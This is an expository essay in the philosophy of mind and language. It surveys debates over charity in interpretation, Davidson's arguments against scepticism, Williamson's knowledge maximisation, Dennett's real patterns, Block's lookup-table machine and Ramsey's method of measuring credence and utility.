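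A name is rigid if it refers to the same thing whichever possible situation we are talking about. "Felix" still refers to Felix when we say that he might have been a better mouser. Williams discusses an objection by Vann McGee that shows why possible situations matter to permutations. Suppose we use a single permutation that replaces Felix with the Moon in every situation. In a situation where Felix exists but the Moon does not, "Felix" will then refer to something that does not exist. We could avoid this by using a separate permutation for each situation, restricted to the things that exist in it. But then "Felix" might refer to the Moon in one situation and to a teapot in another, and so would not be rigid.

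Requiring only that names be rigid would exclude permutations that change from situation to situation, but not a single permutation used in all of them, on which "Felix" always refers to the Moon. Williams thinks the formal argument works with either kind, since we can adjust the predicates to compensate. The preference for natural properties counts against both, because each makes "is furry" apply to things that have little in common.

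## Whether charity defeats radical scepticism, 1977–2012

Lewis wanted a constraint on interpretation that would leave room for error, so that even an ideal theory might be false. Davidson, by contrast, used charity to argue from 1977 that nobody's beliefs about the world could be mostly false. If he was right, charity answers radical scepticism, the view that, for all we know, most of our beliefs about the world are false.

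Sceptics often illustrate their view with a brain that scientists have removed, kept alive in a vat and connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. The brain thinks it is drinking tea in a kitchen when it isn't. Our experiences would be the same if we were in the vat, so how can we know that we aren't? Davidson answered, as Pritchard (2013) explains in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, that no one could have mostly false beliefs. He did not claim that we know most of what we believe, since a true belief may still lack the justification that knowledge requires.

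### From agreement to truth

Davidson never set out the argument in full, as Ward (1989) notes in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, but it amounts to this:

1. People believe what a fully informed interpreter would take them to believe.
2. Every interpreter must use charity, and so must find people mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.
3. What a fully informed interpreter counts as right really is right.
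4. So most of what anyone believes is true.

"Fully informed" here means knowing when and why people hold each sentence true, without knowing what it means. "Most" cannot refer to a simple count, because a person may have infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones. Davidson needs the true beliefs to include the central ones, such as those about everyday surroundings.

Premise 1 is interpretationism, the view that having an attitude consists in being assigned it by the correct interpretation. Someone can reject it if they think that facts about the brain also help determine what people believe.

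Whether charity supports premise 2 depends on the version used. Grandy's principle of humanity doesn't support it, although it gives the better interpretation of the conjuror's spectator, who is rightly taken to have a false belief. If our brains had been put in a vat last night, we would believe that we were at home in the kitchen. Under the principle, we would therefore attribute that false belief, and thousands like it, to someone in that situation.

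The argument needs premise 3 because charity alone gives only agreement. Two astrologers can understand each other perfectly and agree about the influence of Saturn, yet both be wrong. Coll Mármol (2007), in *Menos es más*, observes that sceptics do not object to this kind of agreement. Davidson offered two ways to get from agreement to truth, one through an omniscient interpreter and one through the causes of our beliefs.

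### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would lead a speaker to accept any sentence, but who works out the speaker's meaning by the same method as the rest of us. By applying charity, this interpreter finds that the speaker mostly shares its beliefs. Since the interpreter is never wrong, the speaker must be mostly right. Davidson concluded that massive error is "simply unintelligible".

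Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that Davidson's argument shows only what would be true if an omniscient interpreter existed. Descartes had also relied on an all-knowing being to guarantee his beliefs, but he tried to prove that God exists.

Edward (2026) describes two replies in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson’s omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*. Anthony Brueckner suggested that the interpreter could exist in some other possible world, provided it knew everything about ours. Steven Reynolds imagined a world almost exactly like ours, but with an omniscient interpreter. You have the same beliefs there as here, and the interpreter finds them mostly true. Since the two worlds hardly differ in any other way, your beliefs are mostly true here too.

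These replies seem right. If a perfect thermometer would read 20 degrees in this room, then the room is at 20 degrees, whether or not anybody owns such a thermometer. But if a thermometer is stuck at 20, its reading is no evidence of the room's temperature, and an interpreter who must find agreement is in some ways like a stuck thermometer. Kirk Ludwig showed this in 1992 by imagining an interpreter who is mostly wrong about the world. This interpreter must also use charity, and so must find that we mostly agree with it. By Davidson's reasoning, most of our beliefs would then be false. We could escape this conclusion by showing that nobody can be mostly wrong, but then we would no longer need the omniscient interpreter.

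Ward defends Davidson by asking whether we could interpret a being with only true beliefs, rather than whether it could interpret us. If a sceptic grants that we can make sense of such a being, then on Davidson's view we could in principle interpret its language. We could do that only if we shared most of its beliefs, so we must share most of the beliefs of a being that is never wrong. Jonathan Bennett had used the same example to argue that interpreters need not share most of the beliefs of the people they interpret, since an omniscient being could surely understand someone who was badly mistaken. Ward answers that Bennett has assumed what Davidson denies, that someone could be so badly mistaken.

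But the sceptic doesn't have to accept Ward's starting point. As Ludwig pointed out, a sceptic who accepts Davidson's account of interpretation can still deny that an omniscient interpreter is possible. Davidson himself gave up the example in 1999, writing that it "does not advance my case" and that he could make the case better without it. Pritchard agrees that the argument never needed the example, and thinks it depends mainly on Davidson's view of what gives beliefs their content.

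### The usual causes of a belief

According to this view, our simplest beliefs are about the things that usually cause them. Davidson thought that, in the simplest cases, interpreters must take a belief to be about whatever causes it.

If cows usually cause a certain state in a farmer, that state is a belief that a cow is present. The farmer may mistake a horse for a cow in poor light, but cannot do so nearly every time, because if horses usually caused the state, it would be a belief about horses and would usually be true.

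A cow causes the farmer's belief by way of light, the eyes and the nerves, so an interpreter has to explain why the belief is about the cow and not about something nearer, such as a pattern of light. Davidson's answer was *triangulation*, in which two people react to the same cow and each notices the other's reaction. The cow is the cause their reactions share, not the light that reaches either person's eyes. Davidson held that without such shared reactions there would be no thoughts.

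Pritchard calls this a *transcendental* argument, one that begins with something the sceptic already accepts and shows what must be true for that to be possible. Sceptics have doubts, so they have thoughts. If having thoughts requires being mostly right about ordinary things, then sceptics cannot coherently doubt that they are mostly right.

Michael Williams objected that an interpreter can match words with rabbits only by already knowing where the rabbits are, which is the kind of knowledge sceptics question. Pritchard replies that Davidson does not appeal to observation when he argues that thought of any kind requires triangulation.

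Barry Stroud raised a more serious objection, arguing that transcendental arguments show at most what we must believe, not what is true. In triangulation, each person believes that the same cow is causing the other's reaction, but both could be wrong about the cause.

The distinction Lewis drew against Putnam, between a causal constraint and a sentence about causes, helps Davidson. If real causes fix the content of beliefs, it does not matter what the two people think the causes are. But Davidson then has to show that real causes do fix content. It is not enough to show that interpreters must treat people's surroundings as the causes of their beliefs, for the reason Stroud gives.

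### Two brains in vats

Davidson thought that the past causes of our words and thoughts give them their content. If he was right, the content of a brain's thoughts depends on how long it has been in its vat. Suppose two brains have the same experience, in which they seem to see a cup on a table, and each thinks "There is a cup in front of me".

| | In the vat since birth | In the vat since last night |
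|---|---|---|
| Usual cause of its "cup" thoughts so far | A certain state of the computer | Cups |
| What its thought is about | That state of the computer | A cup |
| Is the thought true? | Yes | No |

The brain that has always been in the vat has mostly true beliefs, but they are about the computer. The other brain spent years among cups before it was put in the vat, so it still means cup by "cup", and it is wrong about nearly everything it seems to see.

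Coll Mármol uses this kind of change of circumstances to argue that a sceptic could accept everything Davidson says about content. Davidson conceded that we may be very wrong about how things are, but not massively wrong. A brain put in a vat last night, for example, is still right that cups hold liquid and that it once went to school. It may be right about what a cat is but wrong about whether any cats are left. Coll Mármol replies that the brain cannot tell when the deception began, and so cannot tell which of its thoughts got their content from real things. Even without that reply, the concession is large, because being right about what cats are would not much comfort most people who worry that they might be in a vat.

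The brain that has been in the vat since birth raises a different doubt. Williams and Brueckner pointed out that an interpreter would take its words to be about the computer, whereas the brain presumably would not. Davidson's argument may show that my belief about the cup is true, but I can't learn from it whether the belief is about a cup or a state of a computer.

It is hard to say what the brain gets wrong. If it says "By 'cup' I mean cups", it speaks truly, because the word refers to the same thing both times, so it has no false belief about what it means. But an ordinary person who says the same sentence also speaks truly, so I can't use the sentence to find out whether I am the person or the brain. Davidson's argument removes the fear that most of my beliefs are false, but it leaves me ignorant of what they are about, which may be just as troubling.

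In *Beliefs-in-a-Vat*, Schönbaumsfeld separates both of these stories from a more radical one. A story about a brain in a vat assumes a world that contains brains, vats and somebody to run the computer. The radical sceptic suggests that no one has ever been in touch with any world. We can't reach this suggestion by adding up ordinary errors. For example, a square tower looks round from far away, but we learn that this is an illusion only by trusting how it looks up close.

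She then argues that in the radical case there could be no beliefs to be mistaken. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined someone trying to give the sign "S" a meaning by concentrating on a sensation and writing "S" in a diary whenever it recurs. Concentrating on the sensation does not settle which feature of it "S" stands for, or what would count as using "S" correctly next time. A mind with nothing outside it would be in this position with every word, including "red". If this argument is right, it refutes the suggestion that nothing but experience has ever existed. It does much less to rule out a brain connected since birth to a reliable computer, because the computer is outside the brain.

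### McGinn's reductio

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, Colin McGinn treated the argument against scepticism as a reason to reject charity. He argued that if interpretation had to be charitable, doubts about the external world and other minds would not arise. He found this absurd and concluded that interpreters do not need charity.

The fact that people have such doubts shows only that massive error *seems* possible. It also seems possible that a village barber shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, but such a barber would shave himself if and only if he didn't. McGinn therefore needs a further reason to think that massive error makes sense.

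His own method of interpretation supplies one. The interpreter first works out what perceptual experiences people have, and only then what they believe and mean. Schönbaumsfeld explains that on McGinn's view, experience can give us concepts such as *red* and *round*, because it represents things as red and round. Other concepts depend on our surroundings. Even a brain kept in a vat since birth could then believe, falsely, that something red and round was in front of it.

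Davidson would say that the brain's belief is about whatever usually causes it. So he and McGinn disagree about whether an experience can represent redness regardless of its usual cause. Schönbaumsfeld uses the diary example against McGinn, arguing that a brain cannot give "red" a meaning just by attending to an experience. This works against someone who thinks we learn "red" by naming an inner sample, but less clearly against someone who thinks experiences represent colours before we name anything. Charity cannot settle the disagreement between Davidson and McGinn, because Davidson's case for charity already assumes an answer to it.

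Stroud had another reason to think that Davidson's argument proves too much. If our beliefs taken together could not be false, he wrote, their truth would no longer be independent of our believing them. But on Davidson's view, what farmers believe depends partly on cows, not the other way around.

### Refutation or diagnosis

Davidson was not sure what he had shown. In 1999 he said he had wavered between thinking that scepticism was false and thinking that it could not get started. He also said he had been happy to join the philosopher Richard Rorty in telling the sceptic to get lost.

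Coll Mármol thinks Davidson should have stopped trying to refute the sceptic and offered what Williams calls a *theoretical diagnosis*, which shows that the sceptic's doubts arise from philosophical assumptions we are free to reject, not from ordinary thinking about knowledge. The sceptic then has to defend those assumptions before anyone has to answer the doubts. Coll Mármol identifies the crucial assumption as the idea that thoughts get their content from inner representations, which stay the same whatever causes them. On that assumption, the scientists could give a brain the thought of a hotel it has never visited by combining representations it already has. If there are no such representations, he argues, the scientists have nothing from which to build the thought.

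Pritchard reads Davidson's later work in much the same way. On his reading, Davidson's answer to scepticism can convince only people who accept his account of thought, and they have no need to refute scepticism as well.

This claim is more modest than Davidson's original one and easier to defend. But Coll Mármol overstates how much the sceptic needs inner representations. A brain put in a vat last night got its thoughts about cups from real cups, as Davidson requires, yet it is still deceived. Coll Mármol's diagnosis may rule out the possibility that we have always been deceived, but not that the deception began recently.

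### Knowledge instead of truth

In 2004 and again in 2007, the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed another version of charity, in which interpreters should maximise knowledge instead of true belief. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, sets out Williamson's main example.

Suppose Emanuel wrongly believes that he can tell people's life stories from their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and confidently makes 20 judgements about her character and past. All 20 are false of Celia but happen to be true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. He also makes 3 judgements about what he sees, such as "She is standing in front of me".

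| "She" refers to | True judgements | Judgements that are knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Celia | 3 | 3 |
| Elsie | 20 | 0 |

An interpreter who maximises truth must say that Emanuel is talking about Elsie, which is absurd. One who maximises knowledge will correctly say that he is talking about Celia, because he can see where she is standing, whereas his judgements would be true of Elsie only by luck. A causal theory also implies that he is talking about Celia, since he is looking at her. But we have many kinds of causal links to many things, and Williamson wanted to explain why only some of these links matter to reference. He suggested that the links that matter are those through which we can gain knowledge.

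McGlynn replies that a causal link can settle what someone is thinking about without giving them any knowledge. Suppose Emanuel sees Celia in a mirror, and his only judgement about what he sees is the false one that she is standing in front of him. He has no knowledge on either interpretation, yet he is still thinking about Celia.

Emanuel would probably notice other things about Celia too, so McGlynn adds a case that doesn't depend on limiting what Emanuel notices. Jane is taking part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only Helen is real. Jane keeps her attention on Helen and correctly judges "She is freckled" and "She has green eyes". These judgements are about Helen, but Jane doesn't *know* they are true. She has been warned that she will hallucinate, and she could easily have looked at one of the imaginary people and made similar judgements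 that were not true.

Williamson could say that Jane's link to Helen would have given her knowledge in other circumstances, such as without the drug. McGlynn has no counterexample to this weaker claim, but the claim is little use against scepticism because it implies only that Jane *could* have had knowledge of Helen, which a sceptic can accept.

Jane's case is not decisive against maximising knowledge over a whole life. An interpreter needs a rule covering all of Jane's uses of "she", most of which occur outside the drug trial. If the best rule is that "she" refers to the woman Jane is attending to, it gives the right answer for Helen too. McGlynn accepts that this reply is important, but points out that it applies equally to Williamson's use of Emanuel. An interpreter who maximised truth over all of Emanuel's uses of "she" might arrive at the same rule and choose Celia, in which case the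 example would give no reason to prefer knowledge to truth.

### Mountains and the Stone Age

Williamson was more concerned with *judgement scepticism* than with brains in vats. Judgement sceptics claim that we systematically misapply some everyday concept, such as that of a mountain. Williamson thought this view harder to dismiss, because people in other cultures might really be making such mistakes. If beliefs by their nature tend to be knowledge, these mistakes must be unusual.

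McGlynn objects that this lumps together very different views. Some sceptics argue that since earlier societies were wrong about science, religion or morality, we may be wrong about these subjects too. An account of belief should allow that those societies were mostly wrong about such things. Williamson used naturalness to prevent one odd result, in which an interpreter who maximises knowledge takes Stone Age people to be thinking about quantum mechanics. But as McGlynn points out, excluding that interpretation does not ensure that we attribute to them the false theories they actually held.

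Other philosophers on Williamson's list do not argue from past mistakes. Terence Horgan argued that a vague object would be incoherent, so strictly speaking there are no mountains. Paul Churchland argued that talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a failed theory of the mind. To answer them, we have to find fault with what they say about vagueness or psychology. Appealing to a general tendency for beliefs to be true would not show where either argument goes wrong.

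An interpretation can also maximise knowledge or true belief without attributing much of either. No choice of referent for "she" turns Jane's judgements about Helen into knowledge, so even the choice that gives her the most knowledge gives her none. The best interpretation of the brain put in a vat last night, taking its whole life into account, still makes it wrong about almost everything it now seems to see. To exclude massive error, Davidson has to add that nobody could have beliefs at all without being mostly right about the things around them when they acquired their words and concepts. This follows from his account of how causes give beliefs their content, if that account is correct. Charity alone shows only that an interpreter who knows nothing else about people's beliefs has to start by treating them as mostly right.

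## Whether interpretation is only a useful instrument, from 1981

A method can work well without describing anything that exists. Sailors can find their position correctly by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth once a day, although there is no such sphere. Attributing beliefs might be like this. If an interpretation is correct only because it predicts what Karl will do, or because it makes sense to us, then we may not be describing anything about Karl when we say he believes the well is poisoned. The view that beliefs are useful fictions is a form of *instrumentalism*. If it is right, anyone who adds a constraint to break a tie between two interpretations is choosing the more convenient instrument and learns nothing more about Karl.

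### Three ways to predict

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explained belief in terms of prediction but tried to avoid the conclusion that interpretation is only a useful instrument. He distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances.

When we take the *physical stance* toward something, we predict what it will do based on what it is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does roughly this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.

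From the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will behave as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the assumption fails and we have to go back to predicting its behavior from physics.

From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict, without knowing anything about its program, that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

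The intentional stance relies on charity. Dennett's rule was to attribute to a subject all the true beliefs that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself include many true ones. A drinker who thinks there is a snake on the bar stool may be hallucinating, but is right about the bar and the stool.

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from this stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. This seems to count even a lectern as a believer, since it behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted only to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because this interpretation gives us no new predictions. We already knew the lectern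 would stay put, and chose the belief and desire to match.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that we may need the intentional stance only because of our ignorance. If Martians could predict everything we do from the movements of our particles, we might be believers for one another but not for them. Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians could predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would miss a real pattern. Dennett concluded that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

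### Noisy bar codes

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the idea of a real pattern more exact. He printed six pictures, A to F, each with ten rows of 90 dots. In each row, his program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to produce five black squares with white gaps between them, a pattern he called "bar code". The program also gave some dots the wrong colour at random.

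Transmitting such a picture by sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message might be "bar code, except for dots 57, 88", followed by the other exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

That last condition matters. Identifying one of the 900 dots takes 10 bits, so a plain list of the nine wrong dots in picture D takes 90 bits. Listing the 90 wrong dots in picture B takes 900 bits, which saves nothing. More efficient codes use fewer bits, and Claude Shannon's theory of information gives the shortest average length that any code for the exceptions can achieve.

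| Picture | Dots in the wrong colour | Plain list of exceptions | Shortest possible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| B | 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| E | 33% | 2,970 bits | 823 bits |
| F | 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

Even with a few bits added to describe the bar code itself, the best code is shorter than the dot-by-dot description for every picture except F. By Dennett's criterion, bar code is therefore real in five of the pictures but not in F, although the same program printed all six.

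The program started with a perfect bar code and then added noise to it, but nobody starts with a tidy set of beliefs that noise later obscures. As Brons (2019) points out in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, the comparison with beliefs works only if we take the noisy picture as what is there to begin with, and the perfect bar code as an idealisation that we find in it.

Dennett also described a world in which nothing is hidden. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off. At each step, a square will be on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, stay as it was if exactly two were, and otherwise be off. Some arrangement of about 10 trillion squares would work as a computer and could play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every square for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good chess player would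 do. The second method carries a small risk of error but takes far less work.

### When two interpretations predict equally well

Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and each predicts what she will do on 100 occasions.

| Result | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 80 |
| Both are wrong | 8 |
| Only Brown is right | 6 |
| Only Jones is right | 6 |

In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones interpret Ella differently, but each predicts correctly 86 times. Their disagreements may be serious. For instance, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thought that if neither could learn from their successes and failures how to improve, no deeper fact could make one interpretation a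 description of Ella's real beliefs and the other not. An interpreter would have to choose between them on practical grounds, such as how much work the predictions take.

Dennett concluded that Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius made indeterminacy look too harmless, since Brown and Jones make different predictions. But he had written in 1981 that radically different interpretations of a human being would hardly ever be equally good in practice. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared interpretation to codebreaking. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense.

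Lewis's credo does not rule out Ella's case, because neither interpretation of her is perfect. Lewis could still doubt that the tie is genuine, because the details of what is happening in Ella just before she acts would favour Brown. Dennett replied that anyone who looks at those details has left the intentional stance. That is a good reason for a busy interpreter to ignore them, but Lewis asked what all the physical facts about a person determine, and those facts include these details.

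### Instrumentalism or mild realism?

In 1981 Dennett described his view as a milder sort of realism. In *Real Patterns* he left the choice between "realism" and "instrumentalism" to anyone who still found the words helpful. According to Brons, Dennett considered himself a kind of realist, but others more often call him an instrumentalist. He gave them some reason to in 1987, when he sketched an emerging consensus among interpretationists that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", though in practice we can't do without talking about them. Fodor and Lepore quote this sketch in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*.

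Dennett's favourite comparison for beliefs was with centres of gravity. A lorry's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and nobody could find it by taking the lorry apart, but if it is too high the lorry will tip over on a bend. He contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

Dennett is right that such patterns don't depend on anyone's noticing them. The length of the shortest description of a picture, for example, is a fact about the picture. But an instrumentalist can accept this. The stars really do appear to move in a regular pattern, even though no celestial sphere carries them. Whether Dennett is a realist about *beliefs* depends on whether a belief is just a pattern in what people do, or something in them that helps to produce the pattern.

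### Block's machine

If having beliefs is just behaving in certain ways, anything that behaves exactly as a believer would must have beliefs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the corresponding view of intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all.

People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers who list all those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would reply. A simple machine then uses the list as follows:

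1. The tester types a remark, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next remark, B.
3. The tester types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its next remark.

The machine will give a sensible reply whatever the tester types, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Similarly, a weak chess player can appear brilliant by playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

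The list would be impossibly long. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only needs to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also extended the example to a robot. If its cameras record grids of black and white dots, they can record only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each sequence.

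An interpreter who considers only behaviour, actual and possible, and the evidence that prompts it must give Block's robot the same beliefs as the person it copies. Dennett's criterion has this result, because the intentional stance would predict both equally well. Dennett did argue that anything predictable in this way must have a certain inner organisation. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we attached it to different equipment, so its inner states are hardly about temperature at all. As we add eyes, ears and the ability to buy fuel, there are fewer other jobs it could do. Dennett thought that in something as versatile as a person, the inner organisation fits the surroundings so closely that almost no other interpretation would work. This is plausible of anything we are likely to meet, but the robot is just as versatile without that organisation,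 because it has an enormous memory instead.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, denies that we need to look inside the machine, and attributes its lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour. The machine doesn't know recent news, since its programmers wrote its answers long ago. Block had argued that this doesn't show a lack of intelligence, because an intelligent castaway would be equally ignorant. The robot is harder to fault for such ignorance, since its movements depend on what its cameras record.

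### The cost of looking inside

The obvious fix is to add a constraint on inner states. This need not exclude everyone whose mind works differently from ours. Block imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, though their psychological mechanisms are very unlike ours. He counted them as intelligent and wanted to exclude only certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies.

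It is hard to say in general what to exclude. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length of a problem. Block replied that requiring this of anything intelligent might exclude humans, because our thought may also involve such searches and manage only because our problems are short. The requirement might also count the wrong things as intelligent. A computer that calculated the paths of all the particles in someone's body could control a robot that behaved just as they do, without any exponential search. Block thought that this computer would not be intelligent either. His verdict is less obvious here than for the list because the calculation, unlike the list, would have parts corresponding to each step in the person's reasoning.

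The repair costs some interpretationists more than others. If the correct interpretation depends on hidden processes, someone who knew everything a subject does and would do could still be wrong about whether it believes anything. Davidson could hardly accept this, since he thought that meaning is essentially public. Lewis could, because his physical facts about Karl included every particle in Karl's body. (The same issue arises when people attribute beliefs to language models.)

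Lewis went further. Elliott quotes him as calling himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires" and complaining that his own 1974 paper was "too behaviouristic". On his developed view, Karl's beliefs and desires are inner physical states that typically result from experience and cause action. He often treated everything a person believes and wants as a single complex state.

Realism of this kind does not by itself exclude Block's robot. At any moment the robot is at some position in its list. Its camera recordings brought it there, and the position causes its next movement. If a whole system of beliefs and desires can be one state, these positions seem to have the right causes and effects. To exclude the robot, Lewis would need a further principle about how such states lead to one another. His test for a constraint is that people should recognise it as something they had always believed.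 The further principle might pass, since nobody thinks that a person who has merely memorised replies in Chinese understands the conversation.

### Numbers for temperatures

If Karl's beliefs are physical states, we still need to know what makes one of them a belief that it is raining. Elliott explains that, for Lewis, contents are indices, labels that we assign to states to keep track of their causes and effects. We use numbers for temperatures in the same way. Temperatures and numbers are both ordered, so we can match hotter temperatures with greater numbers and use arithmetic to reason about heat, even though air at 20 °C does not represent the number 20.

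In Elliott's example, if one system of beliefs and desires normally causes people to seek coffee more than another does, we would, other things being equal, label it with a higher utility for having coffee. The label does not explain why people seek coffee, since we assign it on the basis of what the system causes them to do.

This explains how one state can have two contents. Karl sees Bernard sneaking through the shadows but can't tell who it is. To predict what Karl will do, we should label his state with the content that the person in front of him is sneaking about. In conversation we might also say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about, because Bernard is the person he sees.

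The comparison with temperature also brings back the worry about convenience. Elliott grants that causes and effects leave several labellings open, and compares the constraints used to choose between them to the choice of a unit and a zero point. Nothing about heat makes the freezing point of water the right zero point. If the comparison is exact, these constraints are conventions, and the one Lewis thought was missing may be a convention too.

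The comparison is not exact. Moving the zero point of a temperature scale gives the same temperatures new numbers, but if we relabel the miner's belief that all emeralds are green as a belief that they are grue, we attribute a different expectation to her. Lewis can say that the constraints are part of what "belief" means, because they belong to the theory that defines the word. Then the miner really does believe that emeralds are green, just as water freezes at 0 °C. But this is true partly because of the state she is in and partly because of what we mean by "believes".

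### Reference as an instrument, truth as a fact

Davidson took an instrumentalist view of reference but not of truth. He thought we need referents for words only to work out when sentences are true, and can test a theory only by the truth conditions it gives to sentences. So he saw no reason to prefer the ordinary theory of "Rome" to the one that shifts everything 100 miles south.

In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle* (1996), Jackman objected that truth conditions are theoretical too. We attribute them to sentences to help explain what people do, just as we attribute referents to words to help explain the truth conditions of sentences. He compared reference and truth to atoms and molecules. Atoms explain how molecules behave, but we posit both to explain what we can observe. If being a theoretical posit makes reference a mere instrument, it makes truth a mere instrument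 too.

Davidson could answer that we can at least observe somebody holding a sentence true when it is raining, whereas we never observe reference on its own. Jackman accepts that we test theories of meaning through whole sentences. But this concerns our evidence for reference, and gives us no reason to think reference is less real than truth.

Jackman also denies that the rival theories are equally good. Imagine a distant duplicate of Earth where everything happens exactly as it does here, and a theory on which all our words refer to things there. Someone walks into a room, sees a cat on a mat and says so. According to the rival theory, walking into the room has given this person a belief about a cat on a planet they have never heard of. We could add that they see the distant cat, but then we couldn't explain how they see it. Jackman grants that the rival theory predicts behaviour as well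 as the ordinary one, but argues that it fails to make the person's beliefs intelligible.

An instrumentalist will ask why it should matter what *we* find intelligible. Quine wrote that a translator "is bound to impose fully as much as he discovers". Jackman replies that, for Quine and Davidson, meaning is whatever the best interpretation preserves, so they cannot treat our firm preference for one interpretation as irrelevant to meaning. Someone who thinks that meaning is independent of interpretation can treat that preference as irrelevant, but then has no reason to infer indeterminacy from a tie between interpretations, because there might still be a fact about meaning that we cannot discover. This is a good argument against Quine and Davidson, though it doesn't show that our preference corresponds to anything independent of us.

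### Three separate questions

Much of this dispute runs together whether attitudes are real, whether their contents are unique, and whether the constraints depend on the interpreter's interests. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others:

- A cloud is real even if there is no fact about exactly which droplets belong to it.
- Sherlock Holmes has exactly one address in Baker Street, but he does not exist.
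- Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants, but the plant is there either way.

| | Are attitudes real? | Are their contents unique? | Do the constraints depend on interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes, as patterns in behaviour | Not always | Yes, when patterns compete |
| Davidson | Yes, as what all acceptable interpretations describe | No | No, since every interpreter must use charity |
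| Lewis | Yes, as inner causes of behaviour | Yes, if the interpretation is perfect | No, since they define belief |

Dennett allowed that people in two cultures with different interests might attribute different beliefs to the same person. He added that there would still be a fact about how well each culture's attributions predicted that person's behaviour. So even if interests help to decide between interpretations, the person may still have beliefs.

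We therefore have to settle the worry about convenience separately for each constraint. If we choose Brown's interpretation of Ella because it also fits what she would have done given different evidence, we learn something about her that the 100 predictions did not cover. We learn nothing about her by choosing Jones's because the calculations are easier.

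## Decision theory as a constraint on interpretation, 1980–2023

If one could prove that a person's choices determine a single set of beliefs and desires, an interpreter could not choose between interpretations for convenience. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, seems to offer such proofs. From 1978 Davidson rebuilt radical interpretation around one of them, and many philosophers think Lewis depended on it too.

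### Ramsey's method

Someone who carries an umbrella may think that rain is likely or may just hate getting wet. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure the two separately, in an essay that appeared in 1931, after his death. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* gives the steps in order. For a woman called Karla, they might go like this:

1. Find a proposition that Karla doesn't care about in itself and thinks as likely true as false. Suppose she is indifferent between "a holiday if this coin lands heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, a holiday if tails". Give the holiday a utility of 100 and nothing a utility of 0. If her credence in heads is *p*, the gambles are worth 100*p* and 100(1 − *p*) to her. These are equal only if *p* is 0.5, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derives the same result for any two outcomes she values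 differently.
2. Use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a bicycle and a coin toss for the holiday, the bicycle has a utility of 50. If she is indifferent between a radio and a coin toss for the bicycle, the radio has a utility of 25.
3. Use her desires to measure her other credences. If she is indifferent between the radio and "a holiday if it rains on Friday, nothing otherwise", her credence in rain is 0.25.

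The last step assumes that the holiday is worth the same to her whether or not it rains on Friday.

Ramsey also listed conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the method to work. They must be transitive, for example, so anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must prefer tea to milk. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. In Ramsey's theorem, the preferences fit only one set of credences and, once a zero and a unit are chosen, only one set of utilities.

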